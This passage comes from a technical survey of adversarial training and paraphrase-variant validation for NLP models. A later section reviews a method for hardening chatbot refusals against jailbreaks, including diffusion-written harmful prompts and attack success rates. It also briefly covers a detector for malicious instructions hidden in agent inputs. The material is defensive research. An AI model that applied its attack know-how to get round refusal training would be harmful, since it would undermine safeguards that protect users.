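It doesn't follow that 96–99% of the altered texts would carry a wrong label in training. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested the label directly by asking 378 participants, among other things, whether texts were positive or negative. The participants assessed over 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers.

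Human readers gave 71.86% of the altered texts the original label. But they agreed with the official label on only 88.78% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement and ordinary ambiguity for the other 11. Agreement was 55.4%, barely better than chance, for two attacks that rely on a language model to propose substitutes. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, not significantly different from the rate for unaltered texts.

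The same participants rated TextFooler's paraphrases poorly. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 meant that the altered text "somehow" preserved the meaning and 3 that it "almost" did, TextFooler averaged 2.47 and all nine attacks together averaged 2.11. Most of TextFooler's variants are therefore poor paraphrases, but they are still usable for training sentiment classifiers, because the altered text only has to keep the same sentiment.

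During training, Hauser and colleagues replaced important words with random neighbours from the counter-fitted space, with cosine similarities as low as 0.5, and favoured the more distant ones. Many of these swaps must have changed the meaning. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed, going from 94.57% to 94.82% on news topics and from 97.31% to 97.10% on business reviews. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on the news and from 90% to 30% on the reviews. A label such as "sport" or "positive" usually depends on many words, so it can still be correct after a few bad swaps.

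### What human checking costs

Morris and colleagues paid $0.06 per rating in 2020, or $0.60 per example with ten ratings each. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from the 9,595 film-review sentences in their training set, so rating them all would have cost about $4,400. Rating forty variants of every sentence would have cost about $230,000. Dyrmishi and colleagues paid their crowd workers £3 for a questionnaire that covered nine altered texts and five originals, or roughly 33 pence for one reader's opinion of each altered text.

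Time is a bigger obstacle to human review than money. Adversarial training generates new variants whenever the model changes, and waiting for ten people to read them at every step would take too long. In practice, an automatic check judges the variants during training, and people either calibrate it beforehand or inspect a sample of what it accepted.

### Similarity scores

A sentence encoder is a model that produces sentence embeddings. The usual similarity score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings u and v:

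cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. A filter accepts a variant if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Researchers use the same formula to compare the embeddings of two words.

Morris and colleagues used human judgments to set their thresholds. Crowd workers first judged whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and based on their answers, the researchers required a cosine of at least 0.90 between counter-fitted word vectors. The researchers then generated 100 examples at each of five sentence-level thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Raters agreed on average that the examples generated at 0.98 preserved the meaning. TextFooler had used a much lower word-level threshold, which Jin and colleagues give as 0.7 and Morris and colleagues give as 0.5.

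With the new thresholds and a grammar checker, the average ratings rose to about 4, but the attack usually failed. Its success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on the film-review sentences, and by 71 to 88 percentage points across five datasets. The word threshold had the largest effect, as removing only that threshold raised the success rate on the film-review sentences to 52.9%.

Much of the weakness that TextFooler exposed in BERT therefore came from substitutes that people do not accept as synonyms. But the new success rates probably make BERT look more robust than it is, because strict thresholds also reject valid changes. Hauser and colleagues point out that their crowd workers accepted some swaps that scored below the 0.90 and 0.98 thresholds.

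With the stricter thresholds, the attack also produced far fewer adversarial examples from the 9,595 film-review sentences, 825 instead of 7,382. Morris and colleagues added each set to the original training data and trained BERT five times on each combination. The larger set lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the smaller set raised it slightly. Neither set significantly changed how well the model withstood the two attacks.

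Jin and colleagues had reported that the same kind of training raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and they suspect the earlier gain came from a single lucky run. Their own result doesn't rule out a benefit from full adversarial training, because they generated the examples once and did not search for new ones as the model changed.

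### What the scores measure

Hauser and colleagues found that the probability of a valid swap rises with both word and sentence similarity, but that high sentence similarity does not guarantee one. The attack with the worst human ratings, 1.85 out of 7, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the share of words that the attack changed accounted for 94% of the variation in the similarity score across the classification datasets and target models, and for 97% in the inference tasks. They present this as evidence that both the share and the score are useful measures of how much a text has changed. It also suggests that the score mostly tracks how many words differ, which is a problem if the aim is to find texts that say the same thing in different words.

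Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a system already in use. One component was meant to flag rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same as the original, using a cosine similarity below 0.60 as the test. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug…" and scored 0.9608. The component did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", and on altered quantities.

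A different threshold would not have helped much. The 56 harmful rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993. With both kinds of rewrite weighted equally, even thresholds tuned on the test data were right at most 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Frias attributes the failure to how people write. They can usually reverse an instruction by changing one word, but restating it faithfully in new language means replacing nearly all of them. In his test sets, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, while a full restatement shared about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal changed the embedding less than the restatement did.

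*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that sentence encoders, like word embeddings, place opposites close together. For example, they give "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" similar vectors. The paper tries to correct this by further training encoders on negated and hedged sentences written by a language model.

Encoders do capture some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the best two of nine encoder set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher score 79–90% of the time. But the best cut-off depended heavily on how many words the two texts shared, so no single cut-off worked for both light and heavy rewording. His test sets had only ten pairs for each condition and a single annotator, so the percentages are uncertain.

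### The threshold dilemma

In *DeBERTa-ConPara* (October 2026), Mady, Li and colleagues described the same difficulty in training a detector of AI-generated text to withstand paraphrasing. They had a small language model paraphrase some of the training texts and kept the paraphrases whose cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.85. In preliminary experiments, lower thresholds let through rewrites that changed the meaning, and higher ones removed useful variety.

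The value of 0.85 is thus a compromise for one encoder and one paraphraser, and there is no reason to expect it to suit others. With the encoder in the system Frias audited, it would have kept all 15 faithful rewrites, but also "Administer the study drug".

The paraphrases did not improve Mady and colleagues' best detector, and poor filtering is only one possible reason. Another is that when a language model paraphrases a text written by a person, the correct label arguably changes from "human" to "AI-generated", even if the meaning stays the same. Comparing meanings would not detect this mislabeling at any threshold.

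### Language models as judges

An LLM judge reads both texts, and its prompt can define what counts as equivalent. In *SECA* (2025), Liang, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini an original exam question, its correct answer and a reworded version. The judge had to confirm that each version implied the other, that the new one added nothing and left out nothing essential, and that the meaning and the correct answer were the same.

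Compared with two human annotators, the judge had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.77 and 0.68. It accepted every rewording that the annotators accepted, but one annotator rejected 23% of the rewordings it accepted and the other rejected 32%. These percentages are rough, since the published figures would fit a sample of as few as 52 pairs. The paper also reports almost no errors of meaning in its final set of questions, but the same judge both filtered the questions and counted the errors, so the count could not include the judge's own mistakes.

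Judging whether a rewording keeps the original meaning is probably harder in this pipeline than usual, because the judge receives only rewordings that already push a model towards a wrong answer, and changing the question's meaning is an easy way to do that.

Some filters add a second model that checks whether each text implies the other, but this does not always solve the problem. Frias tested such a model in place of the similarity score. On the first set of texts, it ranked a faithful rewrite above a harmful one 83% of the time. On texts written separately, this fell to 53%, close to chance.

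How much the judge has to catch depends on who writes the variants. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, includes a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each of three language models:

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Same meaning | Unambiguous | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 78% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% |

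Nearly all the paraphrases read well, so fluency doesn't indicate whether a paraphrase is valid. Model size doesn't indicate it either, since the largest of the three models did worst.

Whether a subtle error matters can depend on the task. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), fluent or native speakers checked 20 paraphrases per language. The one English failure turned the answer option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but the question had asked for two *terms*. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that use software tools, gives the example of "standard deviation" reworded as "variance measure". This might pass in conversation, but the variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a tool that took the new wording literally would return a different number. In the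 benchmark's audit, GPT-5.4 scored 46 rewordings of such technical descriptions and found no shift in intent. It was the only judge, and the result would be stronger evidence if people had also checked some of the rewordings.

LLM judges are themselves sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to judges on general evaluation tasks and found low agreement between the resulting verdicts. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because people rated the equivalence of the reworded instructions at only 76 out of 100. Still, a judge whose verdicts depend on how its instructions are phrased lacks the robustness to rewording that it is supposed to help train.

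### When one model writes and judges

It is convenient to have the same model write the variants and check them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tests how sensitive language models are to changes in a prompt, used GPT-4o to both write and check its paraphrases. A change counted as valid if it did not alter the correct answer or remove anything needed to find it. Across all types of change, from typos to paraphrases, 99.8% of the judged cases kept the crucial information. Three experts also labelled samples of the changes most likely to destroy meaning, such as deleted or merged words.

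A model used as a judge might favour its own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to neutral. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews this research and describes self-preference as real but small, and different from model to model. Its own analysis found no detectable self-preference, but it did find that models share a large preference for text written by *any* model. These studies concern the quality of answers, and models might behave differently when judging whether two texts mean the same.

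Shared mistakes seem a more serious risk. A model that overlooks a condition when it rewrites a question may overlook it again when it compares the two versions. A judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. *PTEB* (2025), a test of text embeddings, used Gemma 3 27B both to write paraphrases and to rate their similarity to the originals. The average rating was 4.26 out of 5, and judges from three other model families confirmed that the similarity was high. But in InfiniteScienceGym's manual check, Gemma 3 27B's paraphrases did worst, and people accepted only 62% of them. The two projects paraphrased different material, so the results don't contradict each other, but agreement among language models is no substitute for reading the texts that will be used in training.

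More careful pipelines use different models to write the rewordings and to judge them. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini writes the rewordings, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judge them, and a smaller model checks that the original and the rewording imply each other. The filter keeps only rewordings that pass every check. This should raise precision but lower recall, and the threshold dilemma returns if the judges wrongly reject extensive rewordings more often than slight ones. For its guard models, *Guarding the Meaning* validates a small judge on 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. This is a sensible precaution, although ordinary sentence pairs may be easier to judge than variants that a search has selected to make a model fail.

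### How accurate the check has to be

A search for the highest loss tends to select mislabelled variants, so it needs a far more accurate check than random sampling does. Suppose that 2% of the accepted variants have a wrong label. If training picks variants at random, one example in fifty is mislabelled, which a classifier can usually tolerate. If training uses the highest-loss variant out of 50 accepted for each text, the chance that at least one of the 50 is mislabelled is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, assuming independent errors. In the worst case, where a mislabelled variant always has the highest loss, nearly two-thirds of the selected examples would be mislabelled. To guarantee that no more than 2% are, only about one in 2,500 accepted variants could have a wrong label.

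## Producing semantic variants and covering the range of wordings

A validity check can only reject variants, so a person or program still has to write them, and they have to resemble what people will type. For a given meaning, *coverage* is the chance that the next wording someone uses is among the training variants, or similar enough to one of them that the model handles it equally well.

Even for short texts, exact matches cover few of the possible wordings. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection in which 263 crowd workers read descriptions of 100 information needs and typed what they would search for. Of their 10,835 queries, 5,744 (53%) were distinct. Full sentences can vary far more, so a model always has to generalise from the variants it has seen. How well it can do so depends partly on how the variants were produced.

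### Templates

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska generated examples of negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm from hand-written templates. A template is a sentence with slots, a list of words that can fill each slot, and a label that applies to every result. One of their negation templates, labelled negative, reads "It is @BOOLFALSE@ that this @CATEGORY@ movie is @AUGMENT@ @POSITIVE@." The printed fillers are:

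- @BOOLFALSE@: false, wrong, incorrect
- @CATEGORY@: thriller, horror, comedy
- @AUGMENT@: very, extremely, incredibly
- @POSITIVE@: good, nice, fantastic

The template has four slots with three fillers each, so it yields 3⁴ = 81 sentences, such as "It is wrong that this comedy movie is very nice." A person writes one sentence, twelve fillers and one label. Because they choose fillers that don't change the label, nobody has to check the results individually. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska produced roughly 500 to 1,000 examples per phenomenon this way.

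But all 81 sentences follow the same pattern. A model can classify them all correctly by learning that "It is false that" and two similar phrases reverse a verdict, and still fail on "hardly a masterpiece". Ten fillers per slot would give 10,000 sentences, all with that same pattern. Covering more patterns takes more templates, and a person has to think of each one.

Even the labels are slightly uncertain. "It is false that this thriller movie is extremely good" rules out only extreme praise, so someone who found the film fairly good could say it. Another template labels "not extremely boring" as positive, though it is faint praise at best. The intensifiers triple the number of sentences, but each one makes the label a little less certain.

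La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested how well templates stand in for ordinary text. They trained BERT on film reviews and compared its accuracy on the template sentences with its accuracy on sentences from existing datasets that showed the same phenomena. On negation, it scored 79% on the templates and 86% on the existing sentences. The corresponding scores were 70% and 60% on mixed sentiment, and about 85% and 71% on sarcasm. They consider the templates a solid alternative, but with gaps this large in both directions, they seem a rather rough one. The sarcasm templates, one of which asks someone to throw the film into the ocean, may be too easy.

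### Back-translation and learned rules

Back-translation needs no templates. A program translates a sentence into another language and then back again, and the wording usually changes on the way because most sentences have several acceptable translations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, trained translation systems between English and Portuguese on two million sentence pairs, and between English and French on one million. Such a system assigns a probability P(x′|x) to each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x, which they turned into a score:

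S(x, x′) = min( 1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x) )

Dividing by the probability of getting the original sentence back makes scores comparable between sentences. When a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is shared among them, so even a good paraphrase can have a low probability. Based on crowd workers' judgements of equivalence, the researchers set the minimum score at 0.0008, which accepts paraphrases up to 1,250 times less probable than the original.

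They kept the paraphrases that made a model change a correct answer, and generalised them into search-and-replace rules. If a model that answers questions about images got "What color is it?" right and "Which color is it?" wrong, the procedure continued as follows:

1. Propose rules of different generality, such as "What" → "Which", "What color" → "Which color", and "What" → "Which" before any noun.
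2. Discard rules that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time. The bare rule "What" → "Which" fails here, because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"
3. Choose a small set of rules that cause many errors on different sentences.
4. Ask a person to approve or reject each rule.

The human labour is modest because one decision about a rule covers every sentence it applies to. Experts accepted an average of 8.7 out of 20 rules for image questions and 17.3 out of 20 for film reviews, so the automatic filter let through many bad rules for image questions. The researchers then applied the most widely accepted rules to the training data, four for image questions and 16 for reviews, and retrained the models. Before retraining, the rules made each model fail on 12.6% of the examples in a test set built from correctly answered inputs. Retraining reduced this to 1.4% for image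 questions and 3.4% for reviews, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy.

This is a good result for a procedure that needs few resources, but the test used the same rules as the training, so it doesn't measure how the model handles other wordings. The rules also make only small changes, such as replacing "movie" with "film", "color" with "colour" and "What is" with "What's". In the same study, crowd workers tried to reword inputs so that the model failed. The program's rewordings differed from the originals by an average of 6.2 characters for image questions and 9.0 for film reviews, while the workers' differed by 18.1 and 43.3. The program and the workers succeeded about equally often, but in many cases on different inputs, so similar success rates don't guarantee similar coverage. For image questions, both found an acceptable rewording in 18% of the comparisons, and only one did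 in 34%. For film reviews, the figures were 10% and 31%.

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) present a network that takes a sentence and a target syntactic form, such as a parse tree showing how the words should group into phrases, and writes a paraphrase in that form. A target that begins with a subordinate clause could turn "The film was dull, although the cast was good" into "Although the cast was good, the film was dull." They report that adding such paraphrases to the training data made models more robust to syntactic variation. Someone still has to choose which forms to request, and not every form suits every sentence. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin point out that Iyyer and colleagues try to clean up nonsensical outputs but do not explicitly reject those that change the meaning.

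### People

People can make larger changes than any of these programs, but they have to be paid. In 2020, Larson and colleagues had crowd workers paraphrase requests to a bank at a cost of roughly $0.05 per paraphrase, or about $500 for 10,050 paraphrases. This is affordable for a test set, but at that rate, forty variants for each of 10,000 training examples would cost $20,000.

Paying people to write paraphrases doesn't guarantee variety either. When Larson and colleagues showed workers only the original request, their 5,649 paraphrases contained 946 different words. They then gave some workers a list of "taboo" words that earlier paraphrases had overused. The resulting 5,941 paraphrases contained 1,487 different words, 57% more.

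The quality of human-written variants also depends on who writes them and what they know. For *How You Ask Matters!* (2026), twelve volunteers reworded questions for a system that looks up information before answering. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in language technology or a related field, and they saw the correct answer before they wrote, which helped them keep the meaning. The paper warns that their rewrites should not be taken for what users would type on a first attempt. But human editors, unlike paraphrase generators, can change a text so that the correct answer changes, and write down the new answer as they do so.

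### Prompted language models

Language models have made paraphrases much cheaper. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, repeated Larson and colleagues' study with ChatGPT in place of the workers. They collected about 36,000 paraphrases for $3, or less than a hundredth of a cent each, which is 600 times cheaper than the workers' paraphrases. One of the researchers read every paraphrase of the banking requests and found none that changed the meaning.

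ChatGPT's paraphrases were also more varied than the workers'. Without taboo words, they contained 1,218 different words, compared with 946 in the workers'. Their sentence structure varied more too, with an average of 19.0 edits needed to turn one parse tree into another, compared with 13.7 for the workers'. The researchers then trained classifiers on each kind of paraphrase and tested them on requests from the five datasets that had not been used as originals. ChatGPT's paraphrases led to higher accuracy on a dataset of flight requests (87.6% compared with 79.5%) and were never clearly worse. These public datasets may have been in ChatGPT's training data, which could have helped.

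Some wordings were still missing. ChatGPT used no slang or ungrammatical forms, and it never swapped "NY" and "New York", which the workers did easily. About 5% of its paraphrases were oddly formal. One described a bank as "an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters", a phrase few customers would type.

This was a 2023 model with a plain prompt, and newer pipelines produce variants with very little human work. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol paraphrases survey questions, and a much smaller model filters the paraphrases and checks that the original answer options still fit. Each question gets five paraphrases, and GPT-5.6-Sol then supplies synonyms that turn these into 20 more variants. The researchers had to write paraphrases themselves for only four questions.

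The instructions that keep such variants valid also make them less diverse. The prompt in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) requires Claude Opus 4.6 to stay within 30% of the original length and to keep names, numbers and technical terms exactly as they are. These rules are sensible precautions against changes of meaning, but they exclude a request half as long as the original, or one that replaces a technical term with an everyday word. In *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt deliberately preserved rare content words, so adding the paraphrases to the training data did not relieve the shortage of data that made those words hard to learn.

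Another precaution is to leave out texts that are hard to paraphrase safely. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025), a set of reworded exam questions, does this by excluding any question shorter than ten words. But users often ask short questions, and a small change of wording probably matters most in those.

### How varied the variants are

ChatGPT's variety in Cegin and colleagues' study may partly reflect how little five cents buys. Compared with professional writers, language models do worse. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote for the same headlines. They identified the grammatical constructions in each text and measured their diversity with the Shannon index, borrowed from ecology:

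H = −Σ_i p_i · ln(p_i)

where p_i is the share of construction i among all the constructions in the texts. Four equally common constructions give an index of 1.39. If one of them makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the index falls to 0.94, although a writer who used both sets would know the same four constructions.

The journalists used the most diverse syntax. Newer models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, had less diverse syntax than 2023 models without such training, and their range of word types narrowed even more. The comparison covers only news writing and includes no models newer than 2024, but it suggests that better instruction-following, which makes paraphrases more reliable, can come with a narrower range of expression.

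Explicitly asking for variety can help, but a prompt that works with one generator may be useless with another. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compared ways of prompting models to write queries for an online shop. One of its measures of diversity was the rate at which new word pairs appear. Prompts that did not mention syntax hardly changed this rate, while prompts that specified a syntactic style clearly raised the average. Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 became much more varied, but three models stayed close to their usual phrasing, and Qwen3 became more repetitive.

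Asking an LLM to write as a particular kind of person can change a text more than asking it for a paraphrase. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) starts with the query "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea". An ordinary paraphrase replaces "cause nausea" with "make you queasy". A version for a curious child asks how to feel better "if medicine for sickness makes me throw up". The child's version is more like something a real person might write, but it also changes the meaning more, because not all medicine for sickness is an antibiotic.

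Programs can remove near-copies afterwards. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* counts the words that a rewrite shares with the original, divides by the length of the shorter text, and discards the rewrite if the result is above 0.8. This filter ensures that each variant's wording differs from the original by a minimum amount, but not that the variants differ from one another, so it would accept five nearly identical rewrites.

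### Wordings that nobody would use

A model can produce varied wordings without covering the range that people use, because some of its wordings may be ones that people never would write. Ma and colleagues compared their human queries with 77,004 queries that eight language models wrote for the same topics. For someone worried about a friend who had visited Britain during an outbreak, a typical human query is "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". One model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". The model's query contains terms that the searcher would probably learn only from the search results.

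Overall, 7.4% of the specific concepts in the models' queries appeared in relevant documents but not in the topic description or any human query. Such concepts occurred in 97 of the 100 topics. Two of the five prompts deliberately gave the models text or terms from relevant documents, so the share is probably lower under ordinary conditions. The automatic labels are also imperfect, and annotators confirmed only 68% of the concepts they checked, even by a lenient standard.

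No prompt eliminated such concepts, not even one that told the models to avoid them and gave an example. Selecting among the finished queries removed 99% of these concepts. This worked because the researchers had around a hundred human queries per topic to compare against, which a developer who generates variants to save money does not have.

### Languages other than English

Cegin and colleagues, Gude and colleagues, and most other researchers in this area worked only in English. A simple way to get variants in other languages is to paraphrase in English and translate the result. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* did this for Serbian and Russian. The variants then reflect the ways an English speaker might phrase something and miss choices that English lacks, such as between formal and informal address.

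Direct generation has a related problem, because its output can also read like a translation. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found traits typical of translated text in what models write in English, German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto, with considerably more outside English. A classifier trained on such variants in German would learn to handle text that reads like a translation, whereas its users write ordinary German.

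Translation seems to preserve meaning better than style. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found no significant difference in how well meaning was preserved between languages with a lot of training data and those with little, such as Tagalog and Haitian Creole, though translations into the latter matched professional ones less closely. The evidence on meaning is an embedding similarity of about 0.95 in both groups, but Frias found in English that such scores can miss a reversed instruction.

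Automatic checks in multilingual pipelines can be even less thorough. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrases math problems with instructions to preserve their logic and language. A program then checks that the numbers match and requests a new paraphrase if they don't. This check catches changed numbers but misses a change from "less than" to "more than".

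### Why a list has gaps that a ball does not

An embedding ball differs from a list of wordings because its definition includes the points that training has not visited. A search can start anywhere in the ball and move to any other part of it. Training on the ball also uses a finite number of points, so finiteness alone does not explain why coverage is a problem for lists of wordings.

A neural network's output also changes gradually as its input moves through the ball. Suppose the loss rises by at most 10 per unit of distance. If the loss is 0.1 at some point, it cannot exceed 0.2 anywhere within a distance of 0.01. The loss at each point visited in training therefore limits how high the loss can be nearby, and enough points could in principle give a limit for the whole ball. In practice this would take far too many points, but a search that follows the gradient does not need to visit them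 all.

A list of wordings has neither property. No procedure can derive "hardly a masterpiece" from the 81 template sentences, and a search for the highest loss can only choose among the sentences on the list. Good performance on one wording also does not limit the loss on another, because two wordings of the same verdict can lie far apart in embedding space. Synonym sets are an intermediate case, because a program can construct the combinations that training has not yet used.

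The perturbation ball in classical adversarial training avoids the coverage problem only because the designer defines full coverage as covering the ball. Most of what people write falls outside it.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, build this distinction into a training method for chatbots that should refuse harmful requests. They start from an observation about existing defences, which may withstand a carefully optimised attack but fail when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it. They attribute this to two separate sources of error:

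- **Failure to cover the distribution.** The training prompts represent only a small part of the prompts that could draw out a harmful response.
- **Failure to find the local worst case.** Around each training prompt, the search may miss the perturbation with the highest loss.

Embedding-space training reduces only the error in the local search around each prompt. However thorough that search is, it gives the model no information about prompts elsewhere.

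To improve coverage, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere and so can generate a prompt to fit a given response. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, from prompt to response. They gave LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, the opening of a harmful response for each of 100 behaviours and sampled 1,000 candidate prompts per behaviour. They ran each candidate on the model they wanted to protect, had a judge score how harmful the output was, and kept the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, which gave them 1,600 training prompts.

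Training then perturbs the embeddings of these prompts. In slightly simplified notation, it minimises

E_(y∼D, x∼p_diff(x|y)) [ max_δ ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) ) ] + λ · KL

Here y is a harmful response from the collection D, x is a prompt that the diffusion model generated for it, and r is a refusal. The term in the inner brackets is large when the model is more likely to comply than to refuse. The perturbation δ raises this term, and training lowers it. The KL term, weighted by λ, penalises changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations. The size of the perturbation is effectively unlimited, but the search for it was limited to 20 steps for one model and 40 for the other.

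The paper supports the method with a bound on how far the loss on the diffusion model's prompts can differ from the loss on real ones:

| R_pop − R_diff | ≤ 2Mε

R_pop is the average worst-case loss over the true distribution of prompts for harmful responses, and R_diff is the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. Here ε is the average *total variation distance* between the two distributions, not the radius of a ball. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same prompt.

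A standard inequality limits the difference between the two averages to at most 2Mε, which is 1 if M is 10 and ε is 0.05. The bound is useful only if ε is small, an assumption the paper calls conditional fidelity. If ε is close to 1, the bound is nearly 2M, the largest possible difference. Nobody can measure ε, because the true distribution of prompts is unknown.

The bound also applies to the average over everything the diffusion model would write, whereas training uses 16 prompts selected from 1,000, a finite sample from a different distribution. The selection still helps. In a separate comparison at equal helpfulness, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of attacks with diffusion-written prompts, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour stopped 46%.

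Hu and colleagues tested two models on 100 harmful requests with five kinds of attack. The table shows the share of requests for which an attack succeeded and two measures of usefulness. XSTest measures whether a model still helps with harmless requests that sound risky, and MMLU tests broad knowledge.

| Model and training | Diffusion-written prompts | Most successful other attack | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
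|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 98% | 99% | 100% | 66% | 63.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 88% | 13% | 88% | 46% | 63.7% |
| MixAT | 77% | 4% | 77% | 46% | 61.2% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 23% | 88% | 88% | 54% | 64.4% |
| Distributional Adversarial Training | 32% | 8% | 36% | 46% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no extra training | 99% | 98% | 100% | 75% | 78.9% |
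| Embedding-space training | 92% | 14% | 93% | 54% | 78.7% |
| MixAT | 75% | 5% | 75% | 39% | 77.8% |
| Distributional Adversarial Training | 14% | 5% | 18% | 46% | 77.3% |

The results for Llama 3 support the idea of two separate errors. Training on diffusion-written prompts without perturbing them protects the model against prompts of that kind but leaves it open to other attacks. Embedding-space training on the original prompts has the opposite effect, and only combining the two methods works well against both kinds of attack.

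However, almost all of the improvement over earlier methods is in the column for diffusion-written attack prompts. These come from the same technique as the training prompts, so this test is the closest to the training data. On the other four attacks, the new method does about as well as MixAT, which trains on a mixture of altered texts and perturbed embeddings. No attack in the comparison specifically uses the past tense or translation, the two failures that motivated the work. The comparison shows that training on a broader set of prompts protects against more prompts from the same source, but it doesn't measure how much of the range of human wording that source covers.

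Qwen2.5 loses more performance than Llama 3. Llama 3 keeps its general knowledge, but its XSTest score falls from 66% to 46%, the same score as with embedding-space training alone. Qwen2.5's XSTest score falls from 75% to 46%, and its accuracy on two sets of science questions falls by three to five percentage points.

Hu and colleagues treat a prompt as a trigger for a harmful response and do not require it to keep the meaning of any original, so their prompts are not semantic variants. They need no check on meaning because the model should refuse every one of these prompts. A sentiment classifier or a question-answering system has no single correct output for every input, so a prompt that drifted in meaning would have the wrong label.

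### What cheap generation leaves to be done

For English text and tasks where the label survives a paraphrase, language models have largely removed the cost of writing variants, but not the cost of having people check them. Morris and colleagues paid $0.06 per rating, about 700 times what Cegin and colleagues paid for each ChatGPT paraphrase and slightly more than Larson and colleagues paid a person to write one. A project that has people check every variant therefore saves little by generating them automatically. The savings depend on automatic filters, but similarity thresholds favour variants that stay close to the original, while overlap limits favour those that move away from it.

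More variants do not always help. *Beyond a Single Reference* (2026), a study of translating sign language into text, found that paraphrase quality varied substantially between language models and that adding paraphrases to the training data brought no measurable gain.

Simple paraphrases can be enough for a narrow task. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a small classifier trained to find instructions that an attacker has hidden in material an AI agent reads. One version was trained on malicious sentences that a language model had paraphrased without trying to find wordings the classifier would miss. Another was trained with perturbed embeddings instead. Both had nearly the same trade-off between security and usefulness, though the paraphrases usually preserved slightly more usefulness. Both also protected against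 attacks that repeatedly rewrote their text in response to the defence, although training had included no such attacks. Wrong labels were unlikely to be a problem, because the classifier has only two labels and a paraphrase of a malicious instruction is nearly always still malicious.

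## Searching for the worst wording, and the computing cost

If a language model paraphrases a sentence without being directed to fool a classifier, the classifier may already handle the new wordings well. The inner maximisation has to find the wording that the classifier currently handles worst, and the search has to be repeated whenever the classifier changes. In embedding space, the gradient guides this search with a predictable amount of computation, but searching over written text requires generating candidate wordings and testing them.

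### The price of a gradient step

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications). For a model with P parameters and a text of T tokens, a forward pass takes roughly 2PT operations. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the perturbation takes about another 2PT. An ordinary training step takes about 6PT, because it also computes a gradient for every parameter.

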